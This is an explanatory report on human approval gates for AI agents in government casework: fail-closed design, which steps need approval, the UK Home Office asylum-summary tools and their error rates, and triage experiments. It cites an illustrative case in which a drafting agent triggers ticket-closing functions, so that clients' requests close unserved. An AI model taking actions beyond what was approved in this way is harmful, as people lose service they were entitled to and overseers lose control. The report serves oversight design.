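# Human approval of AI agents' proposals in government case handling, and what happens when no authorised official is available

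## How an AI agent's proposal becomes an official act

Public bodies decide many individual cases from a file, such as whether a claimant keeps a disability payment, a firm may bid for a contract, or an applicant gets a permit. Governments are starting to let AI agents work on these files. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and uses tools to do things such as search records or send letters, so it can carry out a decision as well as write about one.

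One way to keep officials in charge of the outcome is to limit the agent to proposing steps. The agent reads the file and proposes a step, with reasons. A named official who holds the legal power for that kind of step approves or rejects it. If the office cannot reach such an official, the step does not happen. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a step, which steps are serious enough to stop, and what happens to the person concerned during the wait.

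### The case file

Here, a case file is the official record on one person, firm, application or tender that a public body uses to make a decision. *Reporting Case Files* (2026), the Hawaii Department of Accounting and General Services' instructions for state record keepers, describes a case file as several related sets of records about one person, subject or activity that an agency keeps together, such as taxpayer files, loan applications, licence applications and workers' compensation files. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *case file* adds contracts and transactions to the possible subjects, which matters for procurement.

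Files of the same type can contain different documents. Under the Hawaii instructions, record keepers are to sample many personnel files, because an employee who has never taken family leave will have no leave request on file. Any software that reads case files will encounter the same variation. A document may be missing because the claimant failed to send it, a clerk stored it elsewhere, or nobody ever had reason to ask for it.

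An official who handles a case checks that the file is complete, searches other records, asks for what is missing, weighs the evidence against the rule, decides, writes down the reasons and informs the person. Only some of this work changes anything outside the office. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls that part an administrative decision, which it defines as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The definition covers assessing a benefit application and launching an investigation into a person's conduct, although an investigation settles nothing by itself.

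### What changes when an agent prepares the steps

Software has prepared parts of this work for decades. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems in government use into five classes, from hand-coded rules, such as those in American benefits-eligibility platforms, to agents. An eligibility calculator or a risk score turns an input into an output that an official can judge on its own. An agent works through a sequence of searches, readings and actions. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues argue that oversight then has to cover the whole process while it runs. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the outcome no longer comes from a decision made at a single moment.

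Limiting the agent to proposals is an attempt to restore that moment, but at the end of the process. Approving a suspension does not mean the official has checked the choices that led to it, such as which six of forty documents the agent opened. She also has no known error rate to rely on. Rystrøm and colleagues report that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, and good results on other kinds of work are a poor guide, since agents' abilities vary unpredictably from task to task.

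### Four levels of autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, distinguishes four levels of autonomy and illustrates them with the example of scheduling a meeting. The same levels apply fairly easily to a disability payment.

- **Level 1, assistive.** Software suggests free times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. In a benefits office, the software would list claims with overdue medical forms and an official would do the rest.
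- **Level 2, semi-autonomous.** The system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. The benefits agent would draft the suspension and the letter, then wait.
- **Level 3, high autonomy.** On a general instruction, the system books the meeting under permissions that the user has delegated, logs what it did and notifies the user. The benefits agent would suspend the payment and inform an official afterwards.
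- **Level 4, adaptive autonomy.** The system watches for changes in people's availability, proposes or carries out a new booking within set limits, and escalates exceptions. The benefits agent would stop and restart payments as documents came in, and staff would see only the odd cases.

The propose-only arrangement is at level 2 for every step that affects a person, a supplier or public money. The same agent may well work at level 3 when it searches records, because it runs those searches under its own permissions and logs them. Assigning a level to each kind of step is therefore more accurate than assigning one to the whole agent. This is consistent with the Canadian advice that departments should start an agent on read-only access and add the ability to act only for the specific step that requires it.

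The Government of Canada thinks agents belong at roughly Level 2 in many federal settings, with accountable public servants authorising consequential actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A disability file contains medical evidence, so on a plain reading, even letting an agent open one goes against that advice. Requiring approval does not obviously change this, because approval lowers the risk of a wrongful suspension but does little about the risk that the agent leaks a diagnosis.

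### Proposal, gate and reviewer

A *proposal* is a specific step that the agent puts forward, with its reasons and evidence, and that has no effect until an official approves it. "Suspend this payment from 1 May because the review form is overdue" is a proposal, but "This claim looks doubtful" is not, because nobody could carry it out.

A *consequential step* is one that changes someone's rights, money, access to a service or place in a queue, or that commits public funds. The software holds each proposal for such a step at the *approval gate* until an authorised reviewer approves or rejects it. An *authorised reviewer* is a named official who has the legal power, the delegation and the competence to approve that kind of step. One person must have all three, so neither a medical adviser who lacks the power to stop a payment nor a director who cannot assess the evidence can approve stopping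 one.

The six agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which steps count as consequential. If the agent classified its own steps, a single mistake would let a consequential step go ahead without human review.

A gate also needs a rule for when no approval arrives. A *fail-closed* system does not carry out a step if a required approval or check is missing, while a *fail-open* system carries it out anyway. For example, a gate is fail-open if proposals take effect after five days without an objection.

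The fail-closed rule predates AI agents by half a century. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One was fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless someone can show permission. They credited it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that designers of a large system will inevitably overlook some things in it, and that refusal is the safer default for whatever they overlook. They also argued that a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing a legitimate user, who soon notices, whereas one that lists exclusions tends to fail by letting the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed.

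The first argument applies well to case handling. Suppose a technician connects the agent to a new tool that can recover overpayments, and nobody updates the gate's list. The gate will stop the recovery if the list contains the steps the agent may take alone, but will let the recovery through if the list contains forbidden steps.

The argument about mistakes applies less well here because it depends on somebody noticing the refusal. A claimant whose suspension has stalled has no reason to complain, and a claimant whose first payment has stalled may not know that a proposal exists. Refusing access to a stored document leaves the document unchanged, but refusing a step in a case can leave a person without money. "Closed" means that the step is blocked, so the effect on the person depends on what the step would have done.

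The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners now recommend a safeguard similar to the 1975 principle, in which fail-safe settings make agents stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. This works only if something detects the uncertainty, and often the agent itself would have to do so. A missing approval is easier to handle because ordinary software can check for it without relying on the agent's judgement.

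### Which steps need approval

| Step | What it changes | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search a record | Nothing outside the office | Not needed |
| Save a private draft | Nothing while it stays private | Not needed |
| Suspend a payment | A person's income | Needed |
| Refuse a claim | A person's rights and income | Needed |
| Exclude a bidder | A firm's chance of a contract | Needed |
| Send a binding letter | The recipient's legal position | Needed |
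| Reorder a queue | How long each person waits | Disputed |

Official advice supports most of this sorting. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says a human should give prior approval for actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. The Government of Canada's advice on agents is more general. It recommends a review step whenever an agent's action alters the state of a system, for instance by sending, spending or updating a record, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. A search alters nothing, and saving a draft makes a change that anyone can undo by deleting it.

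Under the US National Archives' *Records Basics*, working files become official records once employees other than their creator receive them for purposes such as approval or comment. By that test, an AI agent's proposal becomes a record once it reaches the reviewer, even if the reviewer rejects it.

Drafting can also have unintended effects. The Canadian guide on agents includes an illustrative case in which an agent drafts replies to service requests and routes them to staff. Some of the ticketing system's reply and routing functions automatically mark a request as resolved. During a surge in demand, the agent triggers these functions, requests close, and some clients get incomplete service. The case names no department, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is an ordinary feature of office software. An office therefore has to classify a step by what it triggers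 in connected systems rather than by its label alone.

Reordering a queue is the hard case when deciding which of an agent's actions need approval. It doesn't deny anyone's claim, officials reorder their caseloads all the time and can move a file back up the next day, and requiring approval for every move could use up the time the agent saves. But a claimant who waits three extra weeks for money cannot get those weeks back, and moving one file up moves others down, usually without the people affected ever learning of it.

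The Government of Canada applies its directive on automated decisions to systems that triage applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined. It does not apply the directive to systems that sort applications by rules in legislation that require no judgement, such as age or province of residence. The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so the fact that it applies to a system does not determine whether an official must approve each move.

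A similar question about preparatory work arises under the EU's AI Act, which exempts some systems from its high-risk category, including those that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The firm says they do not apply when a system is part of a larger one, including an agentic system, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A ranking that determines which claims are examined thoroughly could well have that influence. The final guidelines may differ from the draft.

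The definition of a consequential step given above includes a person's place in a queue, so under this arrangement an agent's proposal to reorder the queue must wait for an official's approval. An office that finds this unworkable should change the definition openly. If it instead lets the agent treat reordering as routine, it will have settled whether a place in the queue is consequential without anyone having decided the question.

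### One proposal in a benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office has an AI agent that makes 120 proposals a day. Each proposal needs 12 minutes of review, so the office needs 120 × 12 = 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours, of review a day. Its five authorised reviewers each have six hours a day for this work, which gives 30 hours in total. The six spare hours equal one reviewer's day, so a single absence uses them up. Reviews that took 15 minutes instead of 12 would also use them up.

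One of the 120 concerns a man who receives €800 a month in disability payments. This office requires claimants to return a medical review form within 30 days, and may suspend payment if they fail to do so without good reason. The office sent him the form on 2 March. On 2 April the agent opens his case file, finds the covering letter but no completed form, then searches the incoming post under his claim number and finds nothing. It saves a draft, and needs no approval for any of these steps.

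The agent then submits a proposal to suspend the payment from 1 May and send a letter that announces the suspension and explains how to appeal. It attaches the rule, the covering letter and the empty search result. The gate stops the proposal from taking effect, so the man's payment does not change. It then passes the proposal to a reviewer with authority over disability suspensions.

The reviewer has 12 minutes to check the proposal. She opens the covering letter itself, compares its address with the latest one on file, looks for evidence of a good reason for the delay, and confirms that the rule permits suspension at this stage. If the checks support the proposal, she approves the suspension and the letter. Her approval makes the proposal an official act and the decision hers. The software then carries out both and records her name, the time and the exact text she approved.

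Suppose instead that the reviewer finds a telephone note from 20 March in which the man's sister reports that he is in hospital. The agent had looked for a form, and the office stores telephone notes in another part of the file, so the agent's conclusion was wrong even though its search result was accurate. She rejects the proposal, giving the hospital stay as her reason, and the man receives his €800 in May as usual.

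He also receives the payment if no reviewer opens the proposal before 1 May. The gate fails closed, so the proposal stays on hold without effect and the payment continues. But the telephone note is still unread, and the proposal to suspend him is still waiting for the next reviewer who logs in.

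## Drafting briefings and case summaries

In the benefits example, the reviewer found the agent's mistake because she looked through the file herself. An official with a longer file or less time may have to rely on the agent's account of it. Officials call such an account a briefing, or a case summary if it condenses the record of one case. Drafting one is not a consequential step, so it needs no approval, but the account affects every later approval because it largely determines which facts the official knows when she decides.

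### From case file to briefing

An agent typically produces a briefing in five steps. It retrieves documents, extracts facts from them, finds the applicable policy, drafts the text and attaches references. Each step tends to produce a different kind of error.

During retrieval, the agent searches the file and opens what looks relevant, so the usual error is missing a document, as happened with the telephone note about the hospital stay. A scanned letter that the software cannot search is also likely to be missed. The later steps use only what the agent opened, so they can't recover a missed document.

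When the agent extracts facts, it can drop a qualification. Suppose a doctor writes that a claimant can walk 200 metres on a good day, and that the claimant has a good day about once a week. A briefing that records only "can walk 200 metres" is misleading, even though those are the doctor's words. Or suppose an asylum seeker says that police arrested her in 2019, but that she is unsure of the year. If the summary leaves out her doubt, a later document that gives 2020 will seem to contradict her, and the official may disbelieve her.

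The agent then looks up the rules or guidance that apply, and may use outdated policy. Sometimes it retrieves a version that a newer one has replaced, which software can prevent by checking dates. Official guidance that is itself out of date is a harder problem. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, raises this problem about asylum, where officials rely on country policy notes that are already summaries and that the government is slow to update. An AI tool that condenses these notes produces summaries of summaries, and even a summary that matches its source can be wrong about the country.

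A language model can invent facts when it drafts a briefing or case summary, because it writes new text instead of copying passages. If a file contains one letter and no reply, for example, the model might write that the claimant ignored two reminders. References should expose such errors, but a reference may lead to the wrong page, or to a real passage that does not support the sentence.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

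Omissions from a briefing are harder for an official to catch than false statements. She can check a statement she doubts against the file, but she can find an omission only if she already knows the missing fact or reads the source in full. If she has to read the full source, the briefing has saved her little work. For example, if a summary of a 50-page transcript makes 20 statements, each with a page reference, she can check them with 20 look-ups, but she has to read all 50 pages to check for omissions.

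The person a file is about is the most likely to notice that a fact is missing from it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that asylum seekers in Britain are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the AI summary of it. He also tested four chatbots informally on health questions and found that they no longer made false statements but still left things out. One informal test is thin evidence, but it is plausible that better models will stop inventing facts before they stop omitting them, because a model can check a sentence against its source, whereas deciding what is important requires understanding the case.

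An agent that reliably finds what it has been told to look for may still miss an important fact that nobody listed in advance. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families under supervision for too long. Its caseworkers write a plan with goals for each family, such as a father learning to control his anger, and then record events in case notes. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect the sensitive data, to pick out the notes relevant to the goals, and checked its results against their own labels. They concluded that such tools could help workers by signalling progress or departures from the plan. However, the tools failed to detect developments that only a trained social worker would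 recognise, which is where the practitioners most wanted help. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested two language-model tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) extracts facts from an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, and drafts a summary. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises country policy notes. Neither tool is a full agent. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

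The department ran the ACS pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. For another eight weeks in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

On average, the users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Some interviewees said they saved very little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple.

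Only 26 of the 60 first-phase users answered the survey, and the Home Office discarded the second-phase survey because only six people answered. In the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would continue to use it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The department also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

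To see whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office reviewed a sample of finished cases from both groups. Similar proportions of decisions passed, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. The department concluded that ACS had neither improved nor harmed decision quality. It did not give the sample size, so it is hard to know how large an effect the review could have missed. The interviewees also said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not always aware of what influences them.

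Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before any decision-maker used it, which limits what all of these results can show. They removed 9% because the text was inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested the tool and the specialists together. The saving of 23 minutes excludes the specialists' time, and the finding on decision quality covers only cases whose summaries had passed their check. Nobody tested whether the deciding officials would have noticed the faulty 9% themselves. The Home Office could have tested this safely by giving officials such summaries for closed cases.

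The APS pilot ran from October to December in two other units. Its 50 users logged 270 cases, and the 30 decision-makers in the comparison group logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, while two people (5%) were not. Just over half (54%) would continue to use it, and 75% thought further development, such as adding sources, could make it more useful. These figures measure confidence, and the published results include no independent count of the tool's errors. However, users had references to follow, and the Home Office expected them to open the full policy note.

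The Home Office warned that the pilots were small, that the units were not representative and that all its methods relied on self-reporting. Too few people took part to test whether outcomes differed for all groups of claimants. The department recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards.

### What happened to the filter after the rollout

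The Home Office gave APS to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation.

Members of Parliament put two questions about errors in the weeks before ACS went live. The responsible minister, Alex Norris, answered one in writing on 20 April and gave the pilot's 9% and 23% as the error rates (*Asylum*, 2026). The other was about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April, the day after the launch, and described no check on summaries before use. He said that the tool cannot decide a claim, that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every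 document. The Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate ACS and collect feedback.

Later figures confirm that the pilot's practice of checking every summary did not continue. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked only 203 summaries between April and July. Open Rights Group puts that at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The estimate seems to assume four full months of use, but ACS had been running for only about three by the end of July, so the true share may be somewhat higher, though still far below 100%.

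Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed the first assessment and 45, or 22%, failed. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30, or 15% of the whole sample, failed. Open Rights Group calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. But the two checks used different tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool has got worse.

In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. According to the Home Office's description of the newer marking form, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for consistency. The form also includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A summary could therefore omit the central event of a claim and still pass if the specialist found it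 useful for orientation and consistent with the interview.

The 203 summaries the specialists checked are enough for a reasonable estimate of the error rate, though critics have focused on how small that number is. If the specialists chose them at random, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points either way. But checking a sample, unlike the pilot's filter, does not stop errors from reaching officials. If even 15% of summaries are unfit for use, thousands of unfit ones probably reached decision-makers in the first few months, although the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

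Decision-makers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. People seldom use such channels, so seven reports is weak evidence of how many summaries were bad. It does suggest that the department can't rely on its caseworkers to do the job the specialists used to do.

In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing APS. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, and EIN reports that no equivalent quality control has replaced it.

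The remaining safeguard is the duty to read all the evidence. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials have no duty to check the AI output against the source. Both accounts can be true, because an official can read the whole transcript, as Norris says she must, without comparing the summary with it line by line. If she reads carefully, she will still learn the omitted fact, and the faulty summary may do no harm.

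How carefully the official reads is therefore crucial, and the claimed time saving makes it harder to be sure that she reads carefully. Illingworth observes that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reviewing the transcript, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because the Home Office designed ACS partly to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case, and someone who has already read a transcript may reasonably use a summary to refresh her memory. But the department has not published data showing how much of the saving comes from avoiding rereading and how much from skipping the first reading.

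It is also unclear whether the minutes saved have led to faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculates from Home Office data that the monthly average of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect these figures, so they do not show that the tools slowed decisions. Given these figures, though, minutes saved in a pilot are weak grounds for expecting a shorter queue.

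### The legal dispute

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), Open Rights Group sets out the legal opinion it commissioned on the two tools from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their argument starts from the fact that both tools create new text instead of organising the existing sources, and so may leave out something crucial. They also note that nobody outside the department knows whether the faulty 9% contained invented material or ordinary summarising mistakes.

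As EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their argument, the use of the tools may be unlawful in several ways:

- A public body must make reasonable inquiries before it acts. The Home Office may have breached this duty if it did not properly assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination.
- A decision-maker must consider all relevant evidence. One who relies on the summary may overlook some of it, or base the decision on a material error of fact.
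- Fairness requires the department to tell asylum seekers that it is using AI and to give them the summaries, because they are well placed to correct them.
- The summaries contain sensitive personal data, such as religion and sexual orientation, to which data protection law applies. Without a published equality assessment, the department also cannot demonstrate that it has met its equality duty.

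The barristers were firmest about fairness, and thought the failure to inform asylum seekers was likely to be unlawful. However, their client campaigns against the tools, and their opinion is legal advice, so it shows which arguments a court might hear, not how it would rule. The argument about overlooked evidence would also be much weaker if officials do read everything in practice, as the minister says they must.

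The Home Office said in 2025 that it had completed equality assessments showing compliance, but its critics say it has not published them. Alsherif and Deen report that the department admitted it had not followed the UK government's *AI Playbook*, which calls for meaningful human control at the right stage. The department pointed to the pilots to explain this, although the playbook appeared in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

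The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions. It told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and that staff cannot use them in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). "Navigate" is an odd word for ACS, because the pilot version did not show where in the transcript a fact came from, and in March 2026 the barristers still listed the lack of cross-references as a failing.

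The department says it monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations, but it is not planning an independent audit. The borders inspectorate, which had already found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability were mixed, has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its inspection topics for next year.

### Reviewing every draft

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two offices in Brazil's Federal District where staff took a 20-hour course and then used ordinary commercial chatbots to help write documents. One office handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other examines contracts and spending in the economic development department. In both, the official who wrote each document had to review the AI's text. In the disciplinary office, the head of the unit then had to validate the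 document before the office issued it.

| Office | Year before AI | First year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health department: average processing time | 17.9 days | 14.7 days |
| Economic development: average processing time | 34 days | 17 days |
| Economic development: technical reports issued | 66 | 122 |

The figures are some evidence that an office can review every draft and still work faster, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement, because neither office had a comparison group and the training may have helped. Gomes discloses that he devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report on the first one. That report recorded no AI-related problems, but this is not a measured error rate.

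How the disciplinary office divided the work may matter as much as the review. To protect confidential data, staff asked the AI a legal question without names or case details, and it drafted an outline from ten laws and rules they had loaded. The official read the case file, extracted the facts and added them outside the tool. Because the AI didn't handle the file, it couldn't miss a document or omit a witness's doubt. It could still use outdated policy if nobody replaced the loaded rules when they changed.

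The small number of reports also made the review easier. The economic development office issued 122 technical reports in a year, or roughly one every two working days, whereas the Home Office handles about 17,500 asylum cases a month. England's planning system may provide a test at a larger scale. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, three councils are trying a prototype that summarises householder applications and drafts an initial assessment. The government says a qualified planning officer will approve each assessment, and it hopes to extend the tool nationwide by 2027 if the trial succeeds.

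### What a briefing needs before an official can rely on it

Every fact in a briefing needs a link that opens the source at the right passage. The official can then read the doctor's whole sentence, including the words about good days, and quickly find that no document mentions two reminders. Ordinary software can check that a quoted passage appears in the document, but a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Links to policy should also give the version and the date from which that version applies.

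Links cover only the documents that the agent opened, so a briefing also needs a list of documents not read. Software can compile this list by comparing the file's index with the log of what the agent opened, so it does not depend on the agent's own account. In the benefits example, the list would have included a telephone note dated 20 March, within the 30 days the man had to return his form. A reviewer considering whether he had a good reason for the delay would probably have opened it. The list should also include pages that the software could not read, such as poor scans. It cannot include documents stored outside the file.

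The briefing should also present evidence against the step the agent proposes. For example, before proposing a suspension for a missing form, the agent should check for a hospital stay, a bereavement or a change of address. It should report what it searched for, where it looked and what it found, because a statement that it found no contrary evidence means little if the official can't see how it searched. Even a thorough search can miss a development whose importance only a trained person would recognise, as happened with the Canadian tools.

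A second AI check could find some omissions. UK immigration judges have access to a tool that can comment on whether a draft decision deals with the matters raised in evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Such a check has to work from the original documents, because if it compares the draft with a summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

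The office could also send the briefing to the person concerned and ask what is missing. The barristers advising Open Rights Group regard access to the summary as a right in asylum cases, and sharing it would be a simple way to find omissions. But this takes time, and some people will not be able to answer. The man in the benefits example was in hospital, so the briefing might have sat unopened at his home with the medical form.

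## Recommending which cases come first and where they go

A briefing has no effect until an official opens the case. Triage determines which case she opens next and whether it should go to her team. An agent can triage every case that arrives.

The agent first classifies the case, for example as a new disability claim, a change of address or an appeal. It then scores the case for urgency, an estimate of how much harm a wait would do, and for risk, an estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong, such as fraud or a child in danger. Finally, it proposes a place in a queue, a team to handle the case or an investigation.

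A classification error can send a claim to the wrong team, where it waits until somebody notices. If the agent scores a claim as more urgent than it is, the claimant gets an answer sooner and other people wait longer. If it overestimates the risk of fraud, the claimant may face an investigation and a delay that she did nothing to cause.

### What moving one case does to the others

Suppose an official decides one claim a day and has five waiting. If the agent moves the last claim to the front, that claimant waits four days less and each of the other four waits one day more. If all claims take equally long to decide, reordering them doesn't reduce the total waiting time, but it can still be worthwhile because four extra days without money may hurt one person far more than one extra day hurts each of four others.

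The delays grow when urgent claims keep arriving. In another invented example, a team decides four claims a day, and one claimant is 20th in the queue. The table shows when the team reaches her claim if the agent places new urgent claims ahead of it every day.

| Urgent claims placed ahead each day | Older claims decided each day | Day the team decides the 20th claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
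| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | Never |

Nobody proposed delaying the 20th claim. Each recommendation concerned someone else's claim and may have been right, but an official who approved them one at a time would have seen only the urgent claims, and nothing about the woman whose claim was delayed. Approving each placement therefore does little to protect people whose claims move down, unless the proposal also states how many claims it would delay and how long those claimants have already waited.

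The office could also set a limit, such as 15 working days, after which newer claims can no longer overtake one that is waiting. Ordinary software can enforce this because the rule needs only dates. But in a busy week, some urgent claims will wait behind older ones that are not urgent.

### Three ways to supervise the sorting

An office can have officials approve each placement, or have an official approve the sorting rule and then check a sample of placements. It can also let the agent sort and have officials handle only the exceptions, usually cases where the agent's confidence is low.

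The next table uses invented figures to compare these designs for the benefits office described earlier, whose reviewers have six spare hours a day between them. The office places 150 incoming claims and letters a day, and the agent gets 18 of them wrong. A quick check takes four minutes and catches two-thirds of errors, while a thorough check takes eight minutes and catches all of them. The agent is unsure about 30 items, which include half of its errors.

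| Design | Checks per day | Review time per day | Errors let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each placement | 150 quick | 10 hours | 6 |
| Approve the rule and sample one placement in ten | 15 thorough | 2 hours | About 16 |
| Let the agent sort and handle exceptions | 30 thorough | 4 hours | 9 |

Approving each placement lets the fewest errors through, but it takes four hours more than the office has. Items would then have to wait for someone to place them in the queue.

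Approving the rule and checking a sample of placements takes little work, but it lets most errors through, as do the Home Office's checks on a sample of asylum summaries. The sample is useful for finding patterns. In a month of 20 working days, officials would check 300 placements and find about 36 errors, which is probably enough to notice if, for example, letters from hospitals keep going to the wrong team. But if officials only check whether placements follow the rule, they will miss any errors the rule itself causes.

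Handling exceptions catches errors in the cases the agent is unsure about. The other nine errors are in cases it was confident about, and because nobody looks at those, the office cannot know how many errors there are. It could estimate the number by also checking 12 of the 120 confident placements at random. That would take another 96 minutes, bringing the total to 5.6 hours, which just fits in the time available.

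This combination looks like the best trade-off where a wrong placement is easy to notice and undo. However, it lets most placements take effect without individual approval, which the propose-only arrangement does not allow for changes to a queue.

### Dropping the check on incoming documents

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an unnamed public-sector organisation that receives a continuous stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. Its system summarises each item, chooses the responsible unit, writes a justification and emails the item to that unit. The organisation moved from approving each placement to handling exceptions.

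At first, an expert had to review the classification, summary and justification before the system sent anything. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers expected few misdirected items and no longer thought it worth reviewing every item, so they left this checkpoint out of the working version. The system now sends items automatically unless the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold, in which case it refers them to an expert. It still writes a justification for every item, so there is a record to audit.

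The designers relied on recipients to correct errors, since an official who receives the wrong email can forward it. Safin and Balta say that if the system had written directly to an authoritative case record, it should have first saved a draft for someone to confirm or discard. They give no error rates for either version, so the example shows why designers might drop a check, but not that dropping it was safe.

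The argument about recipients also depends on how soon they open what they are sent. If a unit opens its email every morning, a misdirected receipt is delayed by a day. If a claim for a first payment goes to a team with a three-week backlog, the team may not notice the mistake for three weeks, and the claimant must then wait in the right team's queue. Before dropping a checkpoint, an office should therefore measure both how many items are misdirected and how long they take to reach the right team.

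### The child-protection experiment

The evidence is much better on triage in which officials decide every case. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where child-protection workers decide which reported families to investigate. They can investigate only about 30% of reports, and families they do not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

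Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review the new reports. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a randomly chosen group of families, but not for children in the other families. The score predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. A family that was reported again kept its original assignment. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

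The tool was a statistical model, much simpler than an AI agent. Its developers had trained it on about 500,000 earlier records. It drew mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model would rank the first higher about 76% of the time. It did not recommend what workers should do. Workers did not have to consult it, but their notes show that they did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

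Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. They combined six measures, including injuries, urgent admissions and avoidable emergency visits, into one index.

| Outcome | Result with the tool | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | p = 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries | 21% lower, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children | p = 0.068 |
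| Share of children with the most extreme harm | 60% lower, from about 1.5% to 0.6% | p = 0.004, but not a planned test |
| Number of investigations | No significant change | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The injury result narrowly misses that threshold. The index narrowly meets it, but the researchers had registered only its six parts in advance, not how they would combine them. All six parts did move in the right direction, and the main result held up under several other ways of combining them. The reduction of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of the gap in harm between children the agency removed from home during the trial and those it did not.

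The improvement seems to have come from choosing different families. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children the teams chose not to investigate also had fewer harmful hospital visits afterwards, although that result is weaker.

The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, and many of those children already had an open case or a recent investigation. A risk score estimates how likely harm is, but a team with limited visits needs to know where a visit would prevent the most harm. Similarly, the claimant with the highest score in a benefits queue may not be the one who gains most from going first.

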